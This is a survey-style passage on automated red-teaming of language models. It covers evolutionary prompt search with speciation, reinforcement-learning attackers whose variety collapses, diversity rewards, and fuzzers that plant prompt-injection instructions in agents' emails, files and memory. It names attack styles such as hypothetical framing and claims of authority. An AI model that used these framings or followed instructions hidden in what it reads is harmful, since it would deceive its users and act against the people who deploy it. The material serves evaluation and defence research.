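*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026, Rochester Institute of Technology) studies speciation, in which the program sorts similar prompts into groups, called species, and normally picks both parents of a new prompt from the same species. A weak group can then develop alongside a stronger one, as in a grid, but the evaluator doesn't have to list the risks and styles in advance. The evaluator does have to choose how to measure the similarity of two prompts and how to group prompts by it.

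The study compares two measures. One uses embeddings, with **e**ₚ as the embedding of prompt *p*:

*d*_embedding(*p*, *q*) = [1 − cos(**e**ₚ, **e**_q)] / 2

The other uses entailment, as some validity filters do. A small language model estimates *P*(*p* → *q*), the probability that *q* must be true if *p* is, and does the same in the other direction:

*d*_entailment(*p*, *q*) = 1 − [*P*(*p* → *q*) + *P*(*q* → *p*)] / 2

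This distance is close to 0 only if each prompt entails the other. If *p* repeats *q* and adds a detail, the two probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.3, which gives a distance of 0.4. Other researchers had used entailment to compare models' responses, but it was unclear whether it would work for prompts, since a request is neither true nor false.

In the main experiment, prompts counted as similar if the distance between them was at most about 0.10. That corresponds to a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, or an average entailment probability of at least 0.9.

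The study also compares two grouping methods. In leader-follower grouping, the highest-scoring prompt in each species is its leader, and a new prompt can join only if it is similar to the leader. Incremental DBSCAN groups prompts by density. A prompt with enough similar neighbours becomes a core, and neighbouring cores belong to the same species, so a species can grow into a long chain.

Four harmless requests show the difference: "How do I repair a chair?", "How do I repair a table?", "How do I set a table?" and "How do I set an alarm?" Each resembles the next, but the first and last have little in common. Density grouping could put all four in one species, while a species led by the first would probably exclude the last. With a minimum cosine similarity of 0.8, two linked prompts can be up to 37 degrees apart, so a chain of three links could in principle connect prompts more than 90 degrees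 apart.

### When chains cross topics

Shelar and Desell first tried each combination on 3,139 prompts from earlier runs. To find those that were off topic for their species, they traced each prompt back to its seed, compared it with the seeds using another embedding model, and reviewed 1,492 unclear cases by hand.

| Similarity | Grouping | Species | Grouped prompts in the largest species | Off-topic prompts |
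|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Leader-follower | 356 | 6% | 0.14% |
| Embedding | Density | 167 | 14% | 1.7% |
| Entailment | Leader-follower | 463 | 2% | 6.6% |
| Entailment | Density | 10 | 96% | 80.6% |

Grouping by entailment and density put nearly every prompt into one species that mixed many topics. Enough of the entailment links crossed topics to join unrelated prompts into a chain, even though the entailment measure linked only about half as many pairs as the embedding measure.

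Grouping by embeddings can fail in the same way if the maximum distance is too large. When Shelar and Desell raised it from 0.10 to 0.20, density grouping also put 96% of the grouped prompts into one species.

The number of species also depends heavily on how many prompts must lie close together to form a core. For entailment, the study required five, counting the prompt itself. Requiring only two would have given 86 species instead of ten, but the largest would still have held 88% of the grouped prompts.

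### Two thousand evaluations

Every run started with the same 50 harmful requests from four public datasets and stopped after 2,000 prompts. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, wrote the new prompts and was also the target model. OpenAI's moderation tool scored each response from 0 to 1 for illicit content, and the program cut the score by 15% if the response looked like a refusal. Shelar and Desell ran each configuration, including one without species, ten times.

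The main outcome was the average score of the 50 best prompts found so far. The table gives medians over the ten runs.

| Similarity | Grouping | Score of top 50 | Species | Grouped prompts in the largest species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Leader-follower | 0.69 | 89 | 4% |
| Embedding | Density | 0.80 | 55 | 20.5% |
| Entailment | Leader-follower | 0.63 | 60.5 | 7% |
| Entailment | Density | 0.80 | 2 | 99.5% |
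| None | None | 0.60 | – | – |

Density grouping had the higher median with both measures, but the results don't establish that it is better. Its estimated advantage was 0.050 with embeddings (95% confidence interval −0.113 to 0.215) and 0.156 with entailment (−0.004 to 0.315), and both intervals include zero. The two methods also differ in which prompts can become parents, since leader-follower grouping retires prompts when a species has more than 25 members or a new leader is too far from them.

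The semantic diversity of the top 50 prompts fell in every configuration, and neither grouping method clearly slowed the decline. Final diversity was 0.049 higher with density grouping than with leader-follower grouping when measured by embeddings (interval −0.025 to 0.122), but 0.023 lower when measured by entailment (−0.113 to 0.066).

Some decline was likely from the outset because the first top 50 are the 50 seeds, which cover many topics, while the final top 50 are the winners among 2,000 prompts. Shelar and Desell attribute the decline to the pressure to exploit successful prompts, but they didn't run a version that ignored the scores, so the experiment can't separate that pressure from the effects of mutation.

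The number of species predicted neither success nor diversity well. The configuration with a median of two species tied for the highest score, and configurations with many species did not consistently have more varied top prompts. The count doesn't reflect the size of each species, and it excludes the ungrouped prompts, which made up about a third to two-thirds of the final population.

With embeddings and density grouping, 21 species had a best prompt that scored at least 0.9, and these species covered 20 topics. These figures probably combine all ten runs, because a typical run had only three species whose best prompt reached even 0.8. With entailment and density grouping, 70 ungrouped prompts scored in the top range, but they covered only seven topics, and 34 of the prompts came from a single seed about attacking databases.

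### An attacker that learns

In the Microsoft study *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and a defender against each other and found that the attacks tended to become less varied. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) set out to reproduce this result with other models and a diversity measure chosen in advance.

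The attacker, Qwen2.5-14B, receives a description of a harmful behaviour but no example attacks or list of strategies. In each update, it writes 16 attacks for each of 96 behaviours. The defender, Phi-4-mini, responds, and a classifier gives each attack a reward of 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. The training program then compares each attack's reward *r*ᵢ with the mean *r̄* and standard deviation σ for the same behaviour:

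*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) / σ

A positive *A*ᵢ makes the attacker more likely to write that attack again, and a negative one makes it less likely. If four of the 16 attacks succeed, *A*ᵢ is about 1.7 for each success and −0.6 for each failure. Four successful copies of one attack get the same values as four unrelated successes. If all 16 succeed or all fail, the program sets *A*ᵢ to zero, and the attacker learns nothing from them about how to attack.

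Each round updates the attacker twice and then the defender once. To track progress, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 other behaviours and tested them on the original defender, so changes in the defender could not affect the success rate.

Attack Diversity Retention, or ADR, is the share of the untrained attacker's diversity that remains. Let *d*_b(*u*) be the mean cosine distance between the attacks written for behaviour *b* after *u* updates. Then:

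ADR(*u*) = Σ *d*_b(*u*) / Σ *d*_b(0), summed over the same behaviours

In one run, the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137, so ADR was 0.137/0.228 ≈ 0.60. Comparing only attacks on the same behaviour keeps differences in subject from hiding repetition. But ADR would not fall if an attacker started using the same few approaches for every behaviour and still varied them as much within each one.

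### More success and less variety

Tava set its criteria for reduced diversity beforehand. ADR and its whole 95% confidence interval had to be below 0.75, and the attacker still had to meet several conditions, such as a success rate at least ten points above its starting level. The table gives the three scheduled checks, with confidence intervals for the last one. The success rate is the share of behaviours for which the first attack worked.

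| Measure | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after round 4 | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| ADR after round 8 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| ADR after round 12 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0.61 (0.54–0.68) | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) |
| Success before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Success after round 12 | 85% | 58% | 77% |

All three runs first met the criterion after round 12. Run 1 narrowly missed it after round 8, when its interval reached 0.754.

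Diversity rose early in both runs before it fell. In run 1, ADR rose to 1.41 after the first update and stayed above 1 for eight updates. In run 2, it reached 1.66 after the second update. The reason is unclear, but the first rewards may have disrupted the untrained attacker's existing patterns before training established new ones. An evaluator who checked only these early updates would have concluded that training for success increases variety.

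The final figures may also be less reliable because of when Tava stopped the experiment. Tava stopped after round 12, partly for budget reasons, but had already seen that the intervals in all three runs were below 0.75 at update 22 of 24. ADR was still fluctuating, and in run 1 it had recovered from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates before falling again. Stopping when the results look convincing can exaggerate an effect and make its confidence intervals too narrow. The final check used new samples, but they came from the same attackers and behaviours, and 47–74% of the texts had also appeared in the previous sample.

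There is other evidence that diversity fell. In every run, ADR tended to fall as the number of updates increased, with a rank correlation of about −0.9. The attacks written during training covered 96 behaviours, and their diversity in the last three updates was 66–69% of its starting level.

Part of the apparent loss of diversity came from attacks growing longer, to between 1.16 and 2.07 times their original length. Even before training, pairs of longer attacks had closer embeddings than pairs of shorter ones, so Tava also compared attacks within three length bands. This raised the final figures to 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, which suggests that length accounted for about a fifth of the loss. The upper ends of the intervals were 0.84, 0.75 and 0.80, so diversity still fell, but none of the runs would have met the original criterion on this measure. The correction is incomplete because the longest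 band has no upper limit and most of the later attacks in two runs fell into it.

The strategies changed as well. Tava labelled each successful attack with the closest of seven descriptions. Requests framed as fiction or a hypothetical rose from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three, while requests for the content in another format fell from 53% to 16%.

The runs ended with nearly the same ADR but different mixtures of strategies. In run 1, 79% of successes used hypothetical framing, while successes in run 3 were spread mainly over four strategies, none with more than 32%. The effective number of strategies, calculated from entropy, was about two in run 1 and four in run 3. The strategy labels come from the same embedding model as ADR, and no human checked them, but they suggest that reporting only ADR would have missed a real difference between the runs.

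### Why success crowds out variety

The expected reward explains why an attacker might settle on one approach. Suppose one kind of attack works 60% of the time and another 50%. If the attacker uses the first for a share *p* of its attempts, its success rate is:

0.6*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5 + 0.1*p*

This is highest when *p* = 1, so the best policy never uses the second kind, even though it exposes a weakness almost as serious. If both kinds worked equally often, every mixture would earn the same reward, and the attacker could still drift towards one of them by chance.

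Selection has a similar effect in an evolving pool of prompts, without changing any model's parameters. Shelar and Desell's program focuses on the best species when the average score stops rising, and stops breeding from a species after seven generations without a better prompt. Dividing the pool into species limits how quickly one of them can take over, but which species last still depends on their success.

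Because the two systems are so different, their results make it more plausible that rewarding success alone tends to reduce variety, but they don't establish a general law. The experiments also measured different losses of variety. In the speciation study, the top prompts could become more alike by concentrating on fewer topics, whereas Tava held the behaviour fixed and compared ways of asking for it. Both used small open models, automated judges and embedding distances. Tava trained the attacker with only one kind of reward, so training against a changing defender or the settings of the training program may also have contributed to the loss it found.

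### Rewarding difference as well as success

An obvious remedy is to make variety part of the reward. In the example with two kinds of attack, the evaluator could add the entropy *H*(*p*) of the mixture, multiplied by a weight λ. The attacker would then maximise:

0.5 + 0.1*p* + λ*H*(*p*)

Setting the derivative to zero gives *p*/(1 − *p*) = exp(0.1/λ). With λ = 0.1, the best mixture uses the first kind for 73% of attempts and the second for 27%. The success rate falls only slightly, from 60% to about 57%, and the attempts still cover both weaknesses. With λ = 0.02, the second kind would get less than 1% of the attempts.

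In practice, the program has no information about which attacks are of the same kind, and making the model's word choices more random doesn't make up for this. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two techniques meant to preserve that randomness, but neither restored the variety of attacks. They suggest that the training signal probably has to compare strategies.

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, rewarded prompts that differed from earlier ones. The attacker maximises:

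*R* − β*D* + λ_E*E* + Σ λᵢ*B*ᵢ

*R* is the toxicity of the response, *D* measures how far the attacker has moved from the original language model, and *E* rewards randomness. The *B*ᵢ are two novelty rewards, one for low overlap in wording with earlier prompts and one for low embedding similarity to them. The reward for a prompt falls each time the attacker repeats it, which pushes the attacker toward other prompts.

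When the attacker's task was to add words to film reviews, this method produced about as many toxic responses as ordinary reinforcement learning, with much more varied prompts. Against models trained to follow instructions, it produced both more toxic responses and more varied prompts. Hong and colleagues also tested an earlier method that rewards varied responses from the target model, but its prompts remained repetitive. The evaluator therefore has to reward the kind of variety that the test set needs.

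DiveR-CT, by Zhao and colleagues, changes the reward for success. They argue that a response rated 0.96 for harmfulness is hardly more useful to a tester than one rated 0.83, so an attacker shouldn't give up variety for the higher score. They set a target for the average score, then raise the weight on success when the attacker falls short of it and lower the weight when the attacker exceeds it, so that novelty counts for more.

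The table compares methods at similar success rates. Higher values in the last two columns mean more variety.

| Method | Success rate | Variety of wording | Mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 88.5% | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Curiosity | 86.8% | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| DiveR-CT | 86.9% | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Curiosity, less weight on success | 69.2% | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| DiveR-CT, lower target | 68.6% | 0.83 | 0.39 |
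| Curiosity, least weight on success | 44.4% | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| DiveR-CT, lowest target | 48.5% | 0.84 | 0.40 |

Adding novelty rewards prevented an almost complete collapse in variety and lowered the success rate by less than two percentage points, which is close to the variation between training runs. Further gains in variety required much larger drops in success. Lowering DiveR-CT's success rate from 87% to 49% added only 0.10 to the variety of wording and 0.02 to the mean distance.

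These comparisons changed the rewards but kept the attacker and target the same, so they are stronger evidence that rewarding success alone causes the loss of variety than the two 2026 experiments are. However, the attackers were small models, and the diversity measures resemble the rewards.

The true loss in success rate may also differ from the figures in the table. When Zhao and colleagues rescored the responses with a classifier not used in training, the success rate of the attacker trained only for success fell sharply, so some of its successes probably exploited the first classifier's mistakes. But the loss can be much larger with a stronger target. Against two Llama chat models, the success rate of curiosity-driven training fell steeply at its default settings. DiveR-CT kept a higher success rate with more variety because its weight on success adjusts during training.

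### Distance is not the same as style

In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) object to embedding distance because prompts that are far apart can still use the same style of attack. An attacker rewarded for distance could keep inventing new role-play characters without ever trying another style. The same objection applies to EvoFlint.

Their method, QDRT, rewards named differences. It combines 14 risk categories with 11 attack styles, which gives 154 cells like those in MAP-Elites. In each training step, the program picks a cell with category *c* and style *s* and asks the attacker for a matching prompt *x*. If *y* is the target model's response, the reward is the average over responses of:

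*P*(*c* | *x*, *y*) × *P*(*s* | *x*) × *r*(*x*, *y*)

The three factors are the judges' estimated probabilities that the response falls in the category, that the prompt has the requested style and that the response is unsafe. A prompt with probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9 scores 0.36, while one with 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 scores 0.50. The attacker can therefore score higher with a slightly less harmful response if the prompt matches the requested style better. QDRT also trains four attackers that specialise in different styles, and stores strong prompts separately for each cell.

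The table gives the share of cells filled, followed by the QD-Score, which is the sum of the harmfulness scores of the best prompt in each cell. All three training methods started with the same kind of fine-tuned attacker. GFlowNets train an attacker to write each prompt with a frequency proportional to its reward, so a prompt with a third of another's reward should appear a third as often instead of disappearing.

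| Attacker | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60%, 52.2 | 69%, 51.9 | 73%, 80.0 |
| Success only | 58%, 64.2 | 58%, 63.9 | 68%, 81.2 |
| GFlowNets | 74%, 80.2 | 75%, 77.0 | 80%, 101.3 |
| QDRT | 96%, 102.2 | 98%, 93.9 | 98%, 130.2 |

Training the attacker for success alone made its best prompts more harmful, but it then filled fewer cells than the starting attacker on all three targets, although the drop on Llama was too small to mean much. This suggests that training for success can reduce the variety of recognisable styles and risks, as well as the distances between embeddings.

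QDRT filled nearly every cell, but its QD-Score doesn't measure how much that lowered its success rate. The score counts only the best prompt in each cell, so a cell scores the same whether one attempt in two succeeded or one in 200. Dividing the score by the number of filled cells gives a rough measure of average quality. This average was lower for QDRT than for training on success alone on Llama (0.69 vs. 0.72) and Gemma (0.62 vs. 0.72), but higher on Qwen (0.86 vs. 0.78). The lower averages may only mean that QDRT also filled the difficult cells that the other method left empty.

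The comparison favours QDRT because the reward and the evaluation use the same list of styles, and GPT-4.1 judged style in both. When Wang and colleagues had another model relabel the styles, QDRT still scored highest on all three targets. This makes it less likely that the attackers had just learned GPT-4.1's preferences, but the new judge used the same list. A different list could change the size of QDRT's advantage, and Wang and colleagues leave that test to future work.

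## Tests of AI agents: better seeds, guided mutation and checks on coverage

An AI agent can take actions as well as answer questions. An office assistant, for example, might search a calendar, open an attachment and send an email before it replies. A test of an agent needs a task and an environment, meaning the agent's tools and the material they can access. The test produces a trajectory, the sequence of actions the agent takes and the results it gets back.

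An evaluator can therefore measure variety in what the agent does as well as in the prompts. The table shows four harmless requests to an office assistant.

| Request | Likely actions |
|---|---|
| "What meetings do I have on Friday?" | Search the calendar |
| "Am I busy on Friday?" | Search the calendar |
| "Send Sam the room number for Friday's meeting" | Search the calendar, send an email |
| "Summarise the report Sam sent me" | Search the mailbox, open a file |

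The four requests lead to only three courses of action. A thousand paraphrases of the first request might never make the agent open a file.

The number of different trajectories depends on how much detail the evaluator compares. Almost every run is unique if differences in search terms count, but if only the names of the tools count, reading a harmless email is the same as reading a malicious one. As with Bloom's variants, the evaluator also has to repeat some unchanged tests before attributing a new trajectory to a mutation.

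Agents also read material that neither the user nor the developer wrote, such as emails and web pages. A prompt injection attack hides instructions in this material so that the agent follows them as if they were legitimate commands.

### One seed for each source

*PI-Hunter* (He, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that helps developers find hidden instructions before they release an agent. The tests are ordinary user requests. In the experiments, the environment contains planted instructions, and a test is useful if it leads the agent to retrieve and reveal them.

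PI-Hunter starts by listing the agent's tools and the sources of information that an outsider could tamper with. A language model writes the seeds, and the agent carries them out. A second model checks the trajectories for warning signs, such as a tool call unrelated to the request. The first model then uses this feedback to choose mutation operators. One operator increases the number of items requested from a source, another varies the search terms, and a third rewrites the request as if it came from a new employee who needs background on a project.

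When PI-Hunter finds a planted instruction, it temporarily blocks the instruction or its source so that it has to search elsewhere in the next round. This resembles TurboFuzzLLM's rule of dropping questions it has already answered. He et al. didn't run the system without this blocking step, so the step's contribution is unknown.

The main measure is source recall. If *S*_m is the set of sources that contain planted instructions and *S*_found is the set that PI-Hunter reports, then:

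source recall = |*S*_found ∩ *S*_m| / |*S*_m|

source precision = |*S*_found ∩ *S*_m| / |*S*_found|

Suppose ten sources contain planted instructions and the system reports eight sources, five of them correctly. Its recall is 5/10 = 0.50 and its precision is 5/8 ≈ 0.63. Instruction recall is the share of planted instructions that the system recovers word for word.

He and colleagues varied the seeds and the choice of operators separately. Generic seeds are broad requests that suit the agent's area of work. In the next version, the requests are written with all the sources in mind but don't target any one of them. The full system writes a separate request for each source.

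| Seeds | Choice of operators | Source recall | Instruction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | By feedback | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| All sources together | By feedback | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| One for each source | By feedback | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| One for each source | Random | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| One for each source | A single fixed operator | 0.32 | 0.38 |

Changing the seeds made the largest difference. Mutation guided by feedback found 19% of the compromised sources from generic seeds, whereas a single fixed operator found 32% from source-specific seeds. Good operators did not make up for poor seeds within the ten rounds of the search. For example, mutation can make a request about Friday's meetings longer, more urgent or more detailed without ever making the agent check the mailbox.

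The choice of mutation operators also mattered, but variety alone helped little. Choosing operators at random raised source recall by less than 0.04 compared with using just one, and choosing them based on feedback added another 0.12.

The comparison doesn't show whether the two improvements add together, because no run combined generic seeds with a fixed operator. He and colleagues also don't report how much these results varied between runs, so the small gap between fixed and random operators could be due to chance. Source-specific seeds didn't always do better than generic ones either. Those written for all the sources together had slightly lower instruction recall.

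These figures come from one setting, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, banking, travel and chat tools. A simpler baseline there, in which a language model played a user and talked freely with the agent, had a source recall of 0.35. Despite its added mutation and feedback, PI-Hunter therefore did worse than this baseline when it started from generic seeds, and did better only when it started from better ones.

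### Many tools, few kinds of source

PI-Hunter also measures diversity as the entropy of the sources found across categories such as email, calendar and files, divided by the maximum possible entropy. This corrects for the way source recall in these experiments counts each tool that reads the environment as a separate source, even though several tools may read the same mailbox.

One example run lists 11 such sources. Four of them read email, four read files, two read the calendar and one searches the contacts. The entropy is:

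*H* = −[2 × (4/11) ln(4/11) + (2/11) ln(2/11) + (1/11) ln(1/11)] ≈ 1.26

The effective number of categories is exp(1.26), or about 3.5. The office environment has five categories, so the diversity score for this list would be 1.26/ln 5 ≈ 0.79.

In the seed experiment, source diversity rose from 0.30 with generic seeds to 0.42 with source-specific ones. The score has to be reported with recall, because a system that finds one compromised email tool and one compromised calendar tool scores higher than one that finds the same two plus three more compromised email tools. If only one source is compromised, the diversity score is 0 even when the system finds it.

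### Coverage of a list the generator has read

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, mutate the hidden instructions instead of the user's request. Their generator, AutoPI, follows their own taxonomy, PIAtlas, which classifies injections by how the attacker constructs the text. The version used in the paper has six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques.

For each scenario, AutoPI first tries a fixed seed that comes with the benchmark. If that fails, a language model writes one attempt for each sub-technique and then revises the ones that fail. The search stops at the first success. Technique coverage is the share of the 34 techniques that appear in at least one successful injection.

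The table compares two versions of AutoPI with PIMiner, which reuses strategies learned from earlier attacks, and Climbing the Hill, which trains an attacker by reinforcement learning. The agent ran on Qwen3.6-35B, an open model. The success rates are for equal amounts of compute, but the coverage figures come from runs in which PIMiner and Climbing the Hill had a larger budget.

| Attacker | Scenarios in which it succeeded | Techniques covered | Techniques in 98 successes |
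|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, working through the taxonomy | 42.9% | 31 | 22.9 |
| AutoPI, revising the fixed seed | 68.2% | 20 | – |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 20.4 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 | 16.5 |

The most successful attacker, Climbing the Hill, was far from the most varied, as more than 99% of its successes relied on a claim of authority. The two versions of AutoPI show the same trade-off. The version that revises the seed succeeded more often, but 99% of its successes kept at least one of the seed's techniques. As in GPTFuzzer, a search that starts from one strong text can produce many successes without moving far from it.

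However, the comparison of coverage is partly circular. AutoPI generates its attacks from the same list that the researchers use to count them, so it will naturally cover most of that list. The result doesn't show whether the list splits one category into several or leaves out an important one.

Damianakis and Psounis labelled every attacker's successful texts in the same way. Three separate calls to Claude Opus 5.5 identified the techniques in each text without any information about which attacker wrote it, and a technique counted if at least two calls found it. This stops AutoPI from getting credit for a technique it attempted but didn't use, a risk in Rainbow Teaming's labels. The labelling doesn't make the list of techniques more neutral, so they added two more checks.

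### Equal numbers of successes

Coverage grows with the number of successes, so Damianakis and Psounis compared samples of 98 successes from each attacker. AutoPI still covered the most techniques, but its lead over PIMiner shrank from nine to 2.5.

This check removes the effect of sample size, but it still counts techniques from PIAtlas. The ranking can also change with the size of the sample. Suppose one attacker puts the same five techniques into every text, while another uses a single technique, chosen at random from 30. After *n* texts, the first has covered five techniques, and the second has covered an average of:

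30 × [1 − (29/30)^*n*]

That is about 4.7 techniques after five texts, 5.5 after six and 29 after 98. An evaluator who compared very small samples would rank the repetitive attacker first.

The results were similar on IPI Arena, a benchmark with only 41 scenarios, where no attacker had more than 13 labelled successes. In equal samples, PIMiner covered an average of 16.9 techniques, Climbing the Hill 13.5 and AutoPI 8.8. PIMiner's injections combined about five constructions each, while AutoPI's had fewer than two. When the researchers cut the AgentDojo samples to eight successes, the attackers ranked in the same order, and AutoPI covered the most techniques only at 60 successes.

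Small samples also explain the most striking numbers for Claude Haiku 5.5, the more resistant of the two target models. AutoPI covered 25% to 400% more classes than its rivals, but that was five classes compared with one to four. Each attacker succeeded only four to six times, so one or two more successes could have changed these percentages considerably.

### Embeddings without the goal

The other check compares the successful texts directly instead of using the taxonomy. The researchers removed the attacker's goal from each text, turned the rest into an embedding, and calculated the mean pairwise distance and the Vendi Score described earlier, which is the effective number of distinct items. If the goals had been left in, two copies of one template could have looked different just because one asks the agent to delete a file and the other to send an email.

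Across all the AgentDojo scenarios, PIMiner matched AutoPI with one embedding model and beat it with the other. In the scenarios where the fixed seed had failed, AutoPI came first with both models. Its lead in techniques was also larger in these scenarios, at 26.0 to 20.8 in samples of equal size.

AutoPI's design probably explains part of the difference. It tries the fixed seed first in every scenario, and that seed accounted for 98 of its roughly 406 successes. About a quarter of its successful attacks were therefore the same text once the goal was masked. Leaving out those scenarios gives a better idea of what the taxonomy contributed, but the figures for all scenarios describe the attacks that a user of the tool would have received.

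The embedding results support a narrower claim than the technique counts (31 against 22) suggest. Working through the taxonomy produced varied attacks wherever the seed had failed, but AutoPI's advantage over PIMiner depends on which scenarios and which measure are used.

Relabelling every success with a taxonomy by other researchers would test circularity more directly. If AutoPI also led in coverage under a taxonomy its generator had never used, its lead would be less likely to reflect one way of classifying techniques. Damianakis and Psounis leave other taxonomies to future work.

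### Lower weights for overused seeds

Some agent fuzzers vary what they mutate. *EMBERS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests research agents, which divide a question into smaller ones, search the web and combine what they find. Its seeds are questions that an agent has answered correctly three times. It rewords the question or one of the agent's intermediate searches, then checks whether the answer is still correct.

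It selects seeds at random with unequal weights. If *d* is a seed's mutation depth and *c* is the number of times the program has already chosen it, its weight is:

*w* = exp[−α(*d* + 0.5*c*)], where α = (ln 20)/10 ≈ 0.30

An original question that the program has never chosen has a weight of 1. A mutant at depth three that it has chosen four times has a weight of exp(−0.30 × 5) ≈ 0.22, so the program is between four and five times less likely to choose it next. The penalty for repeated choice spreads the search over more seeds. The program also penalizes depth because each mutation may shift the meaning a little further from the original question.

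In one experiment, 89 of 90 original questions led to at least one failure, so the failures came from a wide range of questions. The weights may not have been responsible for this range. The program ran 1,233 tests, an average of nearly 14 per question, and 41% of them failed. Choosing questions at random with equal probability would probably also have found at least one failure for almost every question.

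Li and colleagues also ran the system without the weights or its rule for keeping new seeds, and the number of failures fell by only 4.59%. Turning off the web searches that the program uses to check facts during mutation reduced it by 27.85%. But the experiment counted failures rather than the questions or defects behind them, so it didn't directly measure the variety that the weights are supposed to protect.

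Some of the failures also came from faulty mutants. People checked 384 mutants and judged that 93% kept the purpose of the question and 89% kept all the information needed to answer it. The most common fault was losing a detail that identifies the answer. The operator with the highest failure rate, 66%, makes the context of a question less explicit, so some of those failures may come from questions that no longer have a single correct answer. Similarly, LEST's judges flagged many requests that had lost their harmful intent.

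### Counting what has been changed

*When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents U-Fuzz, which tests agents that store information between conversations. It keeps a more detailed record, in which each seed combines a question with the state of the agent's memory. Each mutation changes only one of the two, which makes it easier to trace a new error to its cause.

For example, suppose the memory contains the time of Lena's dentist appointment and the time of her train, and the question is "When is Lena's dentist appointment?" One operator could redirect the question to the train. Another could move the appointment in the memory and leave the question unchanged. U-Fuzz treats each combination of seed *x*, operator *o* and mutation target *u* as one item to cover:

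coverage = (triples (*x*, *o*, *u*) tested with a valid mutant) / (all applicable triples)

If a seed has six applicable triples and the program has tested five, coverage is 5/6, or 83%. Ten more paraphrases of the same question would leave it at 83%. The program tries to cover every triple once before it makes extra variants of any. EMBERS, by comparison, describes each mutant only by its original question and the last operator applied, so two changes to different parts of a question can get the same description.

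Like AutoPI's taxonomy, the list of triples can't show what it leaves out, such as a type of memory error that no operator can produce. The list also grows between rounds, because the mutants the program keeps become new seeds.

U-Fuzz keeps a mutant if it makes the agent retrieve a memory that no earlier test has reached, or if it produces a new ranking of retrieved memories. If the retrieved memories are hidden, U-Fuzz looks for new kinds of response instead. Meng and colleagues exclude information about failures from this decision so that repeated successes on one weakness can't dominate the search. AFL similarly rewards new paths through a program.

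In the paper's experiments, U-Fuzz found more unique failures than several other fuzzing methods with the same budget. This required more than reaching many different memories. Retrieving memories that earlier tests had reached, but in new patterns, also helped to find failures.

### Different prompts, same actions

*T-MAP* (2026) combines a MAP-Elites grid with feedback from the agent's trajectory. The grid crosses eight risk categories with eight attack styles, making 64 cells, and stores each prompt and the actions that followed it. The prompts are direct requests from a malicious user, not injections hidden in outside material.

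A language model compares the trajectory of a successful prompt with that of the prompt it is trying to improve. The program also keeps a graph of which tool calls have worked after which others. An attack counts as complete only if the agent carries out the whole harmful task, so an alarming reply followed by a failed tool call doesn't qualify.

The table gives averages over five sets of tools with GPT-5-mini as the agent. The first column of figures shows the reported success rates converted into grid cells.

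| Method | Cells with a completed attack | Different successful trajectories | Self-BLEU | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refining each prompt separately | 10 | 9.2 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Evolution without trajectory analysis | 21 | 12.8 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| T-MAP | 37 | 21.8 | 0.25 | 0.47 |

T-MAP's prompts were the most varied in wording and meaning, and they led to the most courses of action. But its 37 completed attacks produced only about 22 different trajectories, so roughly 15 of the cells repeated another cell's actions. The risk and style labels alone would not have shown this repetition. Embeddings also did not show that one of the two other methods had much more repetitive wording and trajectories, because both had the same average similarity.

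Much of T-MAP's lead in distinct trajectories comes from completing more attacks. About 59% of its 37 completed attacks added a new trajectory, compared with 62% of the 21 completed by evolution without trajectory analysis. Repeats usually become more common as a set grows, so a similar percentage in a larger set suggests that T-MAP's actions were somewhat more varied. Comparing samples of equal size would give a better estimate of the difference.
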